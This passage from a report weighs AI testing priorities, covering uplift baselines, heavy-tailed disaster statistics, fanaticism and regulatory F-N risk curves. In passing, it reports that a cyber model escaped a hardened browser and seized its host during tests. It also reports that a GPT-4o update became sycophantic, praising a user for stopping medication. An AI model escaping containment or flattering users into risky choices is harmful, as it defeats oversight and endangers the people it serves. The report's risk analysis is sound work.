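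For Righetti's model, the Active Site result is more direct evidence of whether people could make a virus, while Zhang's computer-based result is better evidence about knowledge and planning. Neither study followed anyone through the whole process. Zhang's study was less tightly controlled, and ten people answered most of its written questions, alternating between working with AI and without it.

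Later models seem to help more. Anthropic's bacteriophage trial suggested that Claude Mythos 5 saved the teams many days of work, although the saving depends on graders' estimates of the baseline and applies to written reports. Anthropic's later conclusions about Mythos 5.1 and known weapons also suggest a larger uplift.

### How quickly an estimate goes out of date

Even a perfect trial measures only the uplift from the models used at the time. OpenAI released GPT-5 while Active Site's participants were still in the laboratory, and the team published its results the following February. By then, anyone deciding how to test a new model was working with later systems.

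Cybersecurity shows how much can change in a few months. In February 2026, OpenAI first released a model that it treated as having High capability in this area. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the next level, Critical, for its coming model Astra. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach that level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's public release two days later.

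A model counts as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws. OpenAI suspected the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws during it. In work led by experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the host computer.

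The designation describes what Astra can do and involves no control group, so it isn't an uplift estimate. A skilled government hacking team gains less from Astra than a teenager does, and how much either gains depends on the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around them, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, an uplift estimate from February is little guide to what attackers could do with an unprotected Astra in September. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in finding software flaws, assuming that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. They were right to state that assumption, because later readers can use it to decide when to redo the analysis.

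An old result for biology or hacking is best read as a rough minimum for what a newer model without safeguards could add. Even that holds only if the baseline stays the same, which it usually doesn't.

### Without the model, but with what?

The harm a model adds depends on the baseline it is compared with. OpenAI's "net new" criterion gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of a baseline. Most trials compare using AI with using the internet. A company about to release a model may prefer to compare it with the AI systems people can already use.

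Comparing against the tools available on a fixed date, such as 2021, keeps gradual increases visible. If each new model makes attackers 10% more capable than the previous one did, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases attackers are 2.6 times as capable. However, no attacker in 2026 is limited to the tools of 2021, so the comparison can't be used to predict what would happen if a developer refused to help one today.

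The trials had to remove AI from the internet their control groups used, which made it a less realistic alternative. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots and the AI summaries above search results, which left the control group with something closer to the internet of 2021. In the threshold trial Righetti specifies, the control group is allowed to use AI from 2023. If those older models help at all, the same new model will show less uplift in Righetti's trial than in Active Site's.

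The control group's other resources can matter just as much. On one of the eight benchmarks in the computer-based study, novices scored 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI gave no advantage because everyone had received the key scientific paper, so nobody needed help finding it. The evidence is thin, since the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. If the explanation is right, much of the apparent uplift on other tasks may come from help finding the right document, and it would shrink for anyone who already has that document.

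Comparing a model only with its rivals can miss the harm they add together. Suppose three companies have each released a model that crosses both of Righetti's thresholds, and none has effective safeguards. Each company can truthfully report that withdrawing its own model would save nobody, because attackers would switch to one of the other two. By this measure, each company's added harm is zero, although the three models together add 12,000 expected deaths a year.

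If two of the companies then install safeguards that work, the third becomes responsible for the whole 12,000, even though its model hasn't changed. So the rival baseline correctly estimates only what would happen if one company acted alone while the others carried on as before. It is a poor guide to what developers should test for, since it would excuse all of them at once. A company using it may also be tempted to assume that its rivals' models are easy to misuse. Kapoor and colleagues warn against the related shortcut of assuming that closed models are safe without checking how well their safeguards work.

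For dividing testing between everyday and catastrophic harms, the most defensible baseline seems to be a world without advanced AI from any company, with each developer responsible for keeping its own model from contributing to harm. A company that uses a different baseline should name it, because two developers with different baselines can report very different uplift from equally capable models.

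### The same test for everyday harms

Developers mostly ask the counterfactual question about weapons and hacking. It applies equally to common harms, and the answers vary a great deal.

Fake sexual images are one of the clearer cases of AI adding to harm. People made them with Photoshop for years, and a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images of women before current image models existed. Kapoor and colleagues found that open models still added considerably to the harm. Users can adapt a model to produce images of a particular person, and once someone shares the adapted version, others can use it without any skill. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so no company can cut off access.

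How much AI adds to fraud is less clear. A fraudster who sends the same fake bank notice to a million people already has a template, and spam filters can catch such messages whether a person or a model wrote them. A chatbot probably adds more for a fraudster who wants to hold thousands of separate conversations or write in a language they don't speak, since they would otherwise have to pay accomplices. The previous section's example put AI-assisted fraud at $5 billion a year. If fraudsters would have stolen $4.5 billion of that anyway, AI adds $500 million, which at $5 million a death is as bad as 100 deaths instead of 1,000. Even so, a slight improvement in each of ten million scams can add up to a large loss, while uplift in biology matters because of what a handful of people might do with it.

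For someone in crisis, the baseline is what that person would have done without the chatbot. They might have called a friend or a helpline, searched the web, or told nobody. The same mediocre reply does harm if it replaces a call to a good friend, and may do some good if the person would otherwise have told nobody. A developer can see the conversation but doesn't know what the person would have done instead. For information more generally, *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) applies the framework of Kapoor and colleagues, with existing web search as the baseline. That is a sensible start for medical questions, but it leaves out people who would have asked a nurse.

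The subtraction can also give a negative number. Suppose that 1,000 people a year die in category A after bad advice from a chatbot, but that 1,200 of the same ten million users would have died if they had relied on web searches. The chatbot then prevents 200 deaths a year on balance, and a developer deciding whether to offer medical advice at all should count that benefit. Kapoor and colleagues concede that their framework cannot weigh benefits against risks or account for what is lost by not releasing a model. Benefits, like harms, should count only if they would not have occurred without the AI, since advice that a user would have found elsewhere saves no additional lives. Benefits also matter in catastrophic categories. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to obstruct some legitimate security work, including work by people who would repair the flaws that Astra finds.

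The choice between A and B depends largely on how much of the harm in each category AI adds. If B follows Righetti's proportions, AI adds six-sevenths of the harm, or about 860 of the 1,000 expected deaths a year. If it follows the six specialists' medians, AI adds two-sevenths, or about 290. On this argument, A deserves priority if chatbots add more deaths in A than AI adds in B. The number chatbots add depends on what ten million people would have done without them.

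Even a reliable answer to that question would not settle how much testing A deserves, because safeguards work differently in the two categories. When a model refuses to help an attacker, the attacker can still use the tools they would have had anyway, so refusal removes at most the harm that AI added. But a better answer to a sick person can leave them safer than they would have been without the chatbot. If testing shows a developer how to prevent half of the 1,000 deaths in A, it saves 500 people a year, even though the chatbot was already preventing more deaths than it caused.

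## When a few events cause most of the harm

In the example so far, every category B event kills exactly a million people. Real epidemics, attacks and data breaches vary enormously in size, and in some categories a few extreme events cause a large part of the total harm. Severity in these categories is called heavy-tailed, because the rare, very large events are in the far end, or "tail", of the distribution. Heavy tails are a common reason for giving catastrophic harms more attention than the historical record seems to warrant.

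### The share of the worst events

The usual model is the Pareto distribution, a type of power law. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, give a formula equivalent to

P(X > x) = (θ/x)^α

Here X is the severity of an event, θ is the smallest severity the model covers, and x is any severity above θ. The exponent α determines how quickly severe events become rarer. Events at least ten times as severe are a hundred times as rare if α is 2, but only ten times as rare if α is 1, so a smaller α means a heavier tail.

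The share of total harm that comes from the worst fraction q of events follows in three steps:

1. The worst fraction q consists of events above a size x_q for which P(X > x_q) = q. Solving for the size gives x_q = θq^(−1/α).
2. If α is above 1, the mean severity of all events is αθ/(α − 1). Events above x_q follow the same distribution with x_q as the new minimum, so their mean is αx_q/(α − 1).
3. Their share of the total is their share of events multiplied by the ratio of the two means. That is q × x_q/θ, or q^(1−1/α).

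| α | Share of harm from the worst 10% of events | From the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 46% | 22% |
| 1.1 | 81% | 66% |

By comparison, the tallest 1% of adults account for barely more than 1% of all human height.

Suppose the million deaths in category B are an average over epidemics of different sizes, with α at 1.1. Half of these epidemics kill fewer than 171,000 people. The worst 1% kill at least 6 million each and cause two-thirds of all deaths. A developer that planned for a typical epidemic would understate B's expected harm by a factor of about six.

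### Why past averages tend to be too low

When α is 1.1, the largest 0.1% of events account for more than half of the mean harm. A record of 100 events has a 90% chance of containing none of them, and the expected average of records without them is less than half the true mean. The other 10% of records contain at least one and tend to overestimate the mean. Someone with a single record can't tell which kind it is, but it probably underestimates the mean.

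Records of attacks can also mislead because of who the attackers are. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues this using a theoretical model of cyberattacks. Most incidents come from criminals who want money and who make more by attacking ordinary firms than by wrecking shared systems. An attacker who wanted destruction would target those shared systems. The history of cyber incidents therefore under-represents the worst case, and more years of similar incidents would not correct this.

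When α is 1 or less, the model has no finite mean. If we divide severities into bands, each reaching ten times as high as the one before, the harm per event rises tenfold from one band to the next while the number of events falls by a factor of 10^α. If α is 2, each band contributes a tenth as much as the previous one, and the total stays finite. If α is 1, every band contributes the same amount, and the total grows without limit. If α is 0.7, each band contributes twice as much as the one before.

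No epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so the true mean is finite. Analysts can cut the distribution off or give it a thinner tail far out, as *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) notes. Chen and Wang warn that such corrections can give varying or even misleading results. Even the version of category B with α at 1.1 needs a cap, because about a third of its average comes from epidemics that would kill more than eight billion people. Without those, the worst 1% cause about half of the deaths instead of two-thirds.

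### Epidemics

Epidemics are likely to have heavy tails because infections multiply. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that modest differences in growth rate can produce very large differences in death toll. The twentieth round of infection has about 3,300 new cases if each patient infects 1.5 others, and more than a million if each infects two.

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) compiled records of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, with death tolls and durations for 182. They stopped in 1945 because vaccines and treatments cut many later epidemics short. They measured intensity, meaning deaths per year as a share of the world's population, and found that its distribution has a tail with α of about 0.71. They estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza now has a 0.25% chance of occurring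 in any year.

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied total deaths in 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. They estimated an α of about 0.62, then capped deaths at the world's population, which gave a corrected mean of 7 million. The estimate of α is very uncertain. They report 1/α as 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, so it is only 1.2 standard errors above 1, the value below which the mean is finite.

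Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same data and found that a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of severity follows a bell curve, fits equally well. A lognormal always has a finite mean. Corral also doubts that the data are complete, since they list only one epidemic, the Black Death, between 735 and 1485.

The dispute matters less for expected harm than it seems to. Corral's fitted values imply a mean of about 26 million deaths, more than Cirillo and Taleb's 7 million. More than half of the 26 million comes from epidemics that would kill more people than the world contains, but excluding them still leaves about 11 million. A finite mean can still be very high, and in both models much of the harm comes from events far larger than the typical one.

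Righetti used studies of natural epidemics, including Marani's, to estimate how many people a deliberate one would kill. Most of the resulting averages were between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowered these averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. The Black Death is the only epidemic in Cirillo and Taleb's list that killed more than 100 million. Forecasters in Righetti's survey, especially the subject specialists, thought human-made epidemics on that scale were far less likely than the historical data imply. Much of the estimated harm in category B may therefore depend on whether an attacker could cause an epidemic of a size that has occurred naturally perhaps once.

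### Terrorism and cyberattacks

Terrorism has a thinner tail than epidemics. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) analysed 9,101 deadly attacks since 1968 in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*. They report an exponent of 2.38 for the frequency of attacks of exactly a given size. The α used here is the exponent for attacks of at least a given size, which is one lower, 1.38. The mean is therefore finite, and among attacks that kill at least 12 people, the worst 1% would cause about 28% of the deaths.

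Clauset and colleagues rejected the lognormal for these data, but Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, could not rule it out with a larger set of 13,274 attacks. They estimated the probability of at least one attack between 1968 and 2007 as deadly as the one on New York on September 11, 2001, which killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest. After excluding that attack from the data used to fit the curves, they got 30% to 35% with a power law and 11% with a lognormal. Neither curve makes the attack very unlikely, but it is about three times as likely under the power law.

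All these estimates assume that the future resembles the past. A published response, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), points out that a forecast made in 1864 from history alone would have predicted no assassinations of American presidents over the next 40 years, when three took place.

Studies of cyber losses disagree even more, partly because they measure different things. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) estimated α at 0.7 from the number of personal records lost in each data breach. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) found an even heavier tail for hacking incidents since 2014, with α at about 0.35. A lognormal and a Pareto with an upper limit both fitted the 2019 paper's data well, and significantly better than a Pareto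 without a limit. Records are an imperfect measure of harm, because the cost of a breach seems to rise more slowly than the number of records.

Chen and Wang cite studies of financial losses from cyber incidents that put α between 0.6 and 0.7, which implies an infinite mean. In *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022) found a finite mean in a database of more than 200,000 complaints to the French gendarmerie. Many of the complaints came from individuals and small businesses, which may have less to lose in a single incident than the firms in other databases.

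Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, studied events that hit many organisations at once. They used a language model to find more than 150 linked groups of insurance claims from 2020 to 2024, and measured each event's size by its number of victims, as a stand-in for losses. Events ten times as large were five to seven times as rare, which corresponds to an α of roughly 0.7 to 0.85. Extrapolating far beyond their five years of claims, they expect an event 100 times as large as the biggest in their data about once every 206 years, with losses of $100 billion to $250 billion.

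Heavy tails also occur in categories that developers do not treat as catastrophic. Chen and Wang, for example, cite an estimated α of 0.65 for fraud within companies. So the argument supports attention to the largest events in every category, including everyday ones.

### How uncertainty raises the average

Uncertainty about a probability has a similar effect to a heavy tail. Suppose a developer considers yearly chances of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% equally plausible for B. Their average is 0.37%, which implies 3,700 expected deaths a year, compared with 1,000 under the middle estimate. The highest estimate accounts for about 90% of the average.

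Righetti's estimates can be treated in the same way. With AI and no added safeguards, the median was 14,000 expected deaths a year, with a 90% interval from 1,200 to 305,000. The calculation that follows is not Righetti's. It fits a lognormal to the width of the interval:

σ = ln(305,000/1,200)/3.29 = 1.68

mean/median = e^(σ²/2) ≈ 4.1

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, and 3.29 is the number of standard deviations between the ends of a 90% interval. A mean about four times the median would be about 58,000 deaths a year. The same method raises the estimate without AI from 2,000 to about 8,000, so the estimate of deaths added by AI rises from 12,000 to about 50,000. These figures are rough, because a true lognormal with the first interval would have a median of 19,000, not 14,000.

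The method gives a badly misleading result for the six specialists. Their median interval without AI runs from 58 to 237,000 deaths a year, which turns a median of 5,000 into a mean of about 122,000. With AI, the interval is proportionally narrower, and the mean is only about 67,000. Taken literally, these means imply that AI would prevent 55,000 deaths a year, even though both ends of the specialists' interval are higher with AI. The result comes from fitting a curve to group medians that no single forecaster gave. Asking each forecaster for a mean would avoid part of the problem.

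A developer that compares a median estimate for B with a well-measured average for A will underrate B. But if 0.1% is already an average over all the values the developer considers plausible, as in the invented example, uncertainty gives no further reason to favour B.

### The dismal theorem

In a 2009 paper on catastrophic climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that uncertainty can overwhelm a cost-benefit analysis. His argument combines a heavy tail with the assumption that money is worth more to people who have less of it. In a common version of this assumption, an extra dollar becomes 100 times as valuable each time a society's consumption falls to a tenth of its former level. Suppose the chance of reaching each lower level is a tenth of the chance of reaching the one before. Each level then adds ten times as much as the last to the expected value of an extra dollar in the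 future, so the total is infinite. Society should then apparently give up almost everything today to protect a little consumption in the worst future.

Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. When researchers have limited data and don't know how widely outcomes vary, their own uncertainty can produce a heavy tail, even if the outcomes follow a bell curve. Weitzman did not recommend infinite spending. Limiting how bad the worst outcome can be makes the justified spending finite, but the amount then depends heavily on the limit, which nobody knows how to set.

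William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. He argued that people do not behave as if the second condition were true, because they accept tiny risks of disaster, such as an asteroid impact, without paying everything they have to reduce them. Societies can also learn and change course before the worst happens.

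Nordhaus's objection seems strong enough that developers need not base their division of testing on the theorem. If a developer counts each death equally, the expected number of deaths is finite, since deaths cannot exceed the number of people alive. But Weitzman's warning about limits still holds, because in Cirillo and Taleb's model, with α at 0.62, raising the upper limit tenfold would make the mean about 2.4 times as large.

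### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

If a developer also counts future generations, the number of lives at stake can be enormous. Suppose category C has a one-in-a-trillion chance each year of preventing ten quadrillion future lives. Its expected harm is 10,000 lives a year, ten times that of A or B. If the chance were one in a quadrillion, C's expected harm would be only a hundredth of A's, and no evaluation can distinguish between those two probabilities. A developer that multiplies frequency by severity could therefore devote nearly all its testing to whichever scenario has the largest imagined toll.

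Philosophers call this result fanaticism. Nick Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) popularized a version of it. An unarmed stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward the next day. The stranger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile, however little Pascal believes him.

One solution is to cap how much any outcome can count. The St. Petersburg paradox, which Chen and Wang describe, shows why it is not enough to make value grow more slowly without a cap. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, and it doubles with each further toss. The expected prize is infinite, yet few people would pay more than $20 to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed valuing money by its logarithm, so that each extra dollar counts for less. This makes the expected value of the original game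 finite, but if the prizes grow fast enough, it becomes infinite again.

A ceiling on how much one event can count does solve the problem. Suppose a developer counts n deaths in one event as 10 million × n/(10 million + n), which can never exceed 10 million. B's million deaths then count as about 909,000, while C's expected harm falls almost to nothing. But a disaster that kills eight billion people counts as only about 12,000 deaths worse than one that kills four billion, which few people would accept.

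Another reply is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested treating a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 as zero. B's chance of 1 in 1,000 a year is above that threshold, but its chance on any single day is about 1 in 365,000, so whether the rule excludes B depends on the period chosen. A slightly higher threshold would also exclude all of category A's 10 million incidents, because each has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone, even though together they cause 1,000 deaths a year. A threshold makes sense only if it applies to the combined effect of a whole policy, and even then any exact figure is arbitrary.

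Some philosophers accept fanaticism. In *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), Hayden Wilkinson argues that rejecting it also leads to problems. Most people would agree that a slightly less likely disaster is worse if it is vastly larger. Repeating that comparison many times leads from the certain death of 1,000 people to a minute chance of an immense catastrophe, and each outcome seems worse than the one before. Anyone who denies that the final gamble is worse than the 1,000 deaths has to reject one of these comparisons or deny that if A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.

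The objection is strong against category C but not against category B, which is a billion times as likely, so a developer can reject the Pascal's mugger argument for C and still take B seriously.

### When one model fails everyone at once

The contrast between predictable everyday harms and unpredictable catastrophes assumes that everyday harms occur independently. Cirillo and Taleb make this contrast when they object to comparing deaths in epidemics with deaths in car accidents or falls from ladders. One fall doesn't cause another, so yearly totals change little. If the 10 million incidents in category A were also independent, the yearly toll would have a standard deviation of about 32 and would almost always be between 900 and 1,100.

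The number of incidents varies more when they share a cause. Wheatley and colleagues found that the variance in the number of large hacking breaches was two to three and a half times what it would be if the breaches were independent. One of the largest events in Henderson's data was an accident. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed computers around the world.

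Harms from chatbots are unusually likely to share a cause, because one model may serve hundreds of millions of people. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In one exchange that a user posted online, the model praised someone for stopping their medication.

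OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it concluded had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. The update did well in automated evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update on April 28. No one knows how many people the update harmed, so the case shows how widely a fault can spread but not how severe the harm is.

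If a faulty update made every incident in category A ten times as likely to kill, it would add about 170 deaths in one week, more than five times the normal standard deviation. If nobody noticed for a year, about 10,000 people would die instead of 1,000. With a 10% chance of such a year, A's expected toll would be 1,900 deaths a year, but most records would still show about 1,000. A's past average would then understate its expected harm for the same reason that B's does.

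A year-long fault like this would also count as a catastrophic harm, because a single cause would have killed thousands of people. It would be hard to recognise, since each death would look like an isolated case of bad advice. Developers can't rely on a model's steady record carrying over to its next version, which is a reason to retest everyday behaviour before every update.

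## A thousand deaths at once or a thousand separate deaths

A developer can measure severity per event or per victim, meaning how much one affected person loses. The event in category B kills a million people and a fatal piece of advice in category A kills one, so B's event is a million times as severe per event but equally severe per victim, because each victim loses their life. Each category still causes 1,000 expected deaths a year. A developer could accept all of these numbers and favour B anyway if it believes that a death counts for more when many other people die in the same event.

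### Limits on large accidents

Regulators of chemical plants and dams faced this question long before AI developers did. One of their tools is the F-N curve, a graph that plots the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people against N.

Suppose a chemical plant could have two kinds of accident. A fire that kills 10 people happens once in 2,000 years on average, and a gas leak that kills 100 happens once in 20,000 years. The frequency of accidents that kill at least 10 people is 0.0005 + 0.00005 = 0.00055 a year, and the frequency of those that kill at least 100 is 0.00005 a year.

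The regulator draws a criterion line on the same graph, and the plant's curve should stay below it. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* describes such a line by its starting point, its slope and any cut-off. Leaving out the cut-off, the formula is

F(N) = C/N^α

C is the highest acceptable frequency of accidents that kill at least one person. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the line is straight, with a slope of −α. An event ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare if the slope is −1, and a hundred times as rare if it is −2.

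Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published one point on such a line. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document for inspectors, assumes a slope of −1 through that point. The Dutch values have a slope of −2. *Gezondheid en veiligheid in de Omgevingswet* (Roels, Verweij and colleagues, 2014), a report for the Dutch public health institute, gives them for 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths, and the Dutch value for 50 deaths in the table is calculated from the slope.

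| Deaths in one accident | British limit, extended at slope −1 | Dutch value at slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The invented plant meets the British criterion for both 10 and 100 deaths, but it exceeds the Dutch value by a factor of 55 for 10 deaths and 500 for 100.

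Neither country derived its numbers from a theory of how much deaths matter. HSE based its limit on a cluster of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

The Dutch values began as firm limits in the 1980s, but in 1993 the government turned them into guide values that local authorities may exceed if they give reasons. In 2002 it examined the effects of making them binding again. Roels and colleagues report that this would have affected 89,000 homes and cost tens of billions of euros.

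The Netherlands has since moved away from F-N curves. Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing for local officials, explains that the curves did not match how administrators and residents think about danger. A new law replaces the test with "attention areas", where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. The law took effect on January 1, 2024 (Boeve and Groothuijse, 2024, *Kroniek van het omgevingsrecht*).

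### What each slope implies for A and B

If we extend each line to one death and to a million deaths, we can see how it would rank the two categories. These limits apply to single industrial sites, so only the comparison between A and B is meaningful here.

The British line allows one fatal accident per century and one accident with a million deaths per 100 million years. A has 1,000 fatal incidents a year and B has a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an accident with a million deaths, so each exceeds its limit by a factor of 100,000. A slope of −1 treats A and B as equally bad because it gives no extra weight to deaths that occur together.

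On the Dutch line, A exceeds its limit a millionfold and B a trillionfold, although A would not appear on an actual Dutch curve because the test starts at ten deaths. If a slope of −2 is used as a measure of harm, each death counts in proportion to the total number of deaths in the same event. B would then be as bad as a billion separate deaths a year. Hardly anyone would accept a billion separate deaths to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths.

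Even a much milder formula, in which the harm of an event is N^1.1 instead of N, makes B about four times as bad as A. Nobody has a good way to tell whether the exponent should be 1, 1.1 or 1.2, yet the choice would determine how testing is divided between A and B.

In guidance it has since withdrawn, HSE noted that research had questioned formulas that explicitly give large accidents extra weight, and it made expected deaths the preferred measure. Large accidents can still affect what an operator has to spend on safety. An operator must adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal advice that this judgment should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". The withdrawn guidance values preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices and mentions a suggested upper limit on cost of ten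 times the benefit. An operator whose site poses a risk close to intolerable might therefore have to spend up to £16.5 million per death prevented.

HSE also limits the risk to each individual. For members of the public who bear a risk in the wider interest of society, the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. HSE regards a chance below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. If each of A's 10 million incidents happens to a different user, each of them is exactly at the limit. B's risk, spread evenly over eight billion people, is 1 in 8 million each, which is within the broadly acceptable range. A regulator that looked only at individual risk would therefore be concerned about A but not B.

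### The case for counting disasters extra

Many deaths at once do damage that the same number of scattered deaths does not. Category A kills about three people a day across many countries, and hospitals keep working. An epidemic that kills a million people in a few months could fill the hospitals, and patients with heart attacks or difficult births would die for lack of a bed. A town that loses half its people at once may also lose its school, its local trades and most of the people who would have cared for the survivors.

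People seem to care about such effects. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, a 1985 article, describes research in which the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to judge some 90 activities and technologies on more than their death tolls, including whether a hazard could wipe out a community, make an area uninhabitable or affect future generations. Respondents saw dynamite as deadly but fairly controllable, and nuclear power as uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. The Dutch values rest on a similar concern. Roels and colleagues say the values are meant to limit the disruption of society after a serious accident.

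A developer can include these effects without changing the value of a death. *Evaluating Alternatives Involving Potential Fatalities* proposed in 1980 that analysts model the direct personal impact of deaths separately from their indirect impact on society, and then combine the two. Suppose the collapse of hospitals in B would kill another 200,000 people. B's expected toll rises from 1,000 to 1,200 a year, which is a reason to test it more than A. The loss of a community is harder to quantify, but the developer can add it to the estimate as a separate harm. If the developer then also multiplied the deaths by a factor for disasters, it would count the same damage twice.

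### The case against a multiplier

Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff objected to such multipliers in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984). They argued that the number of deaths is a poor guide to how much an accident disturbs society, because much depends on what the accident seems to reveal about future danger. A train crash may kill dozens of people but have little effect beyond the victims' families. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant caused no immediate deaths but transformed the regulation of American nuclear power. Slovic and colleagues recommended that analysts work out the likely consequences of an accident in detail instead of using formulas based only on N.

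Gas safety in Britain is another case where concern did not depend on the size of the accident. In the late 1990s, gas killed about one in 1.5 million members of the public a year, a risk HSE would normally call broadly acceptable. HSE took firm enforcement action anyway, because some landlords were avoiding cheap safety checks and putting their mostly young tenants in danger. A chatbot that contributes to one suicide can raise similar concern if the conversation reveals a fault that millions of other users are exposed to. That is a reason to investigate thoroughly even when only one person has died.

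There is also a moral objection to giving deaths in B more weight. Suppose a developer counts deaths in B double, and has to choose between testing that would prevent 600 expected deaths in B and testing that would prevent 1,000 in A. It would choose B, and on average 400 more people would die than if it had chosen A. The developer would owe the people who died in A an explanation of why their lives counted half as much, and the fact that they died separately is not a good one.

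Dividing risk more fairly can make a larger disaster possible. Suppose a dangerous job is certain to kill Ann and leaves Ben safe, while another arrangement gives each of them an independent 50% chance of dying. The average is one death either way. Most people would find the second arrangement fairer, but it has a 25% chance of killing both. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that this conflict between fairness and avoiding disasters is general. Under his assumptions, anyone who consistently prefers to spread risk equally must also prefer a gamble on the number of deaths to a certain toll with the same average, whereas someone averse to disasters must prefer the certain toll.

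B therefore deserves extra weight for the additional damage a mass death causes, but probably not for the mere fact that its victims die together.

### Many headaches and one life

Many everyday harms, such as a rude reply or an hour wasted on wrong instructions, are far smaller than any of the 1,000 deaths in A. An expected-harm calculation gives each a small positive number, so enough of them will outweigh any number of deaths. Philosophers disagree about whether to add harms in this way.

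T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) contains a well-known case against adding up harms across people. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, where equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour left, and his injury will not get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him at once, however many millions are watching. He argues that a moral principle must be justifiable to each person separately, and no single viewer's loss comes close to Jones's suffering.

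One objection is that people regularly accept serious harm for the sake of entertainment. Television companies build masts knowing that a worker will occasionally fall, and few people think broadcasting should stop. A defender of Scanlon can reply that each worker accepted a small risk in return for pay, while Jones is in agony now. The reply is less useful to an AI developer, which usually deals in risks to people it can't identify.

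Another objection is that comparing people one at a time seems to give no reason to save five lives instead of one. Scanlon answers that when the individual losses are equal, the additional people must affect the decision, because otherwise their lives would not count at all.

Alastair Norcross, by contrast, argued in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that enough mild headaches can outweigh a death. He reasoned that a large enough number of people suffering something slightly less bad than death is worse than one death, a still larger number suffering something slightly milder is worse again, and so on down to headaches. Opponents can resist this argument in the same ways as Wilkinson's argument for fanaticism. Norcross also pointed out that a lower national speed limit would save lives, yet most people think it acceptable to drive faster for convenience. But the drivers who save time also bear the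 risk, so this example does not show that it is acceptable to let one person die to spare others a headache.

### Claims that are close enough to compete

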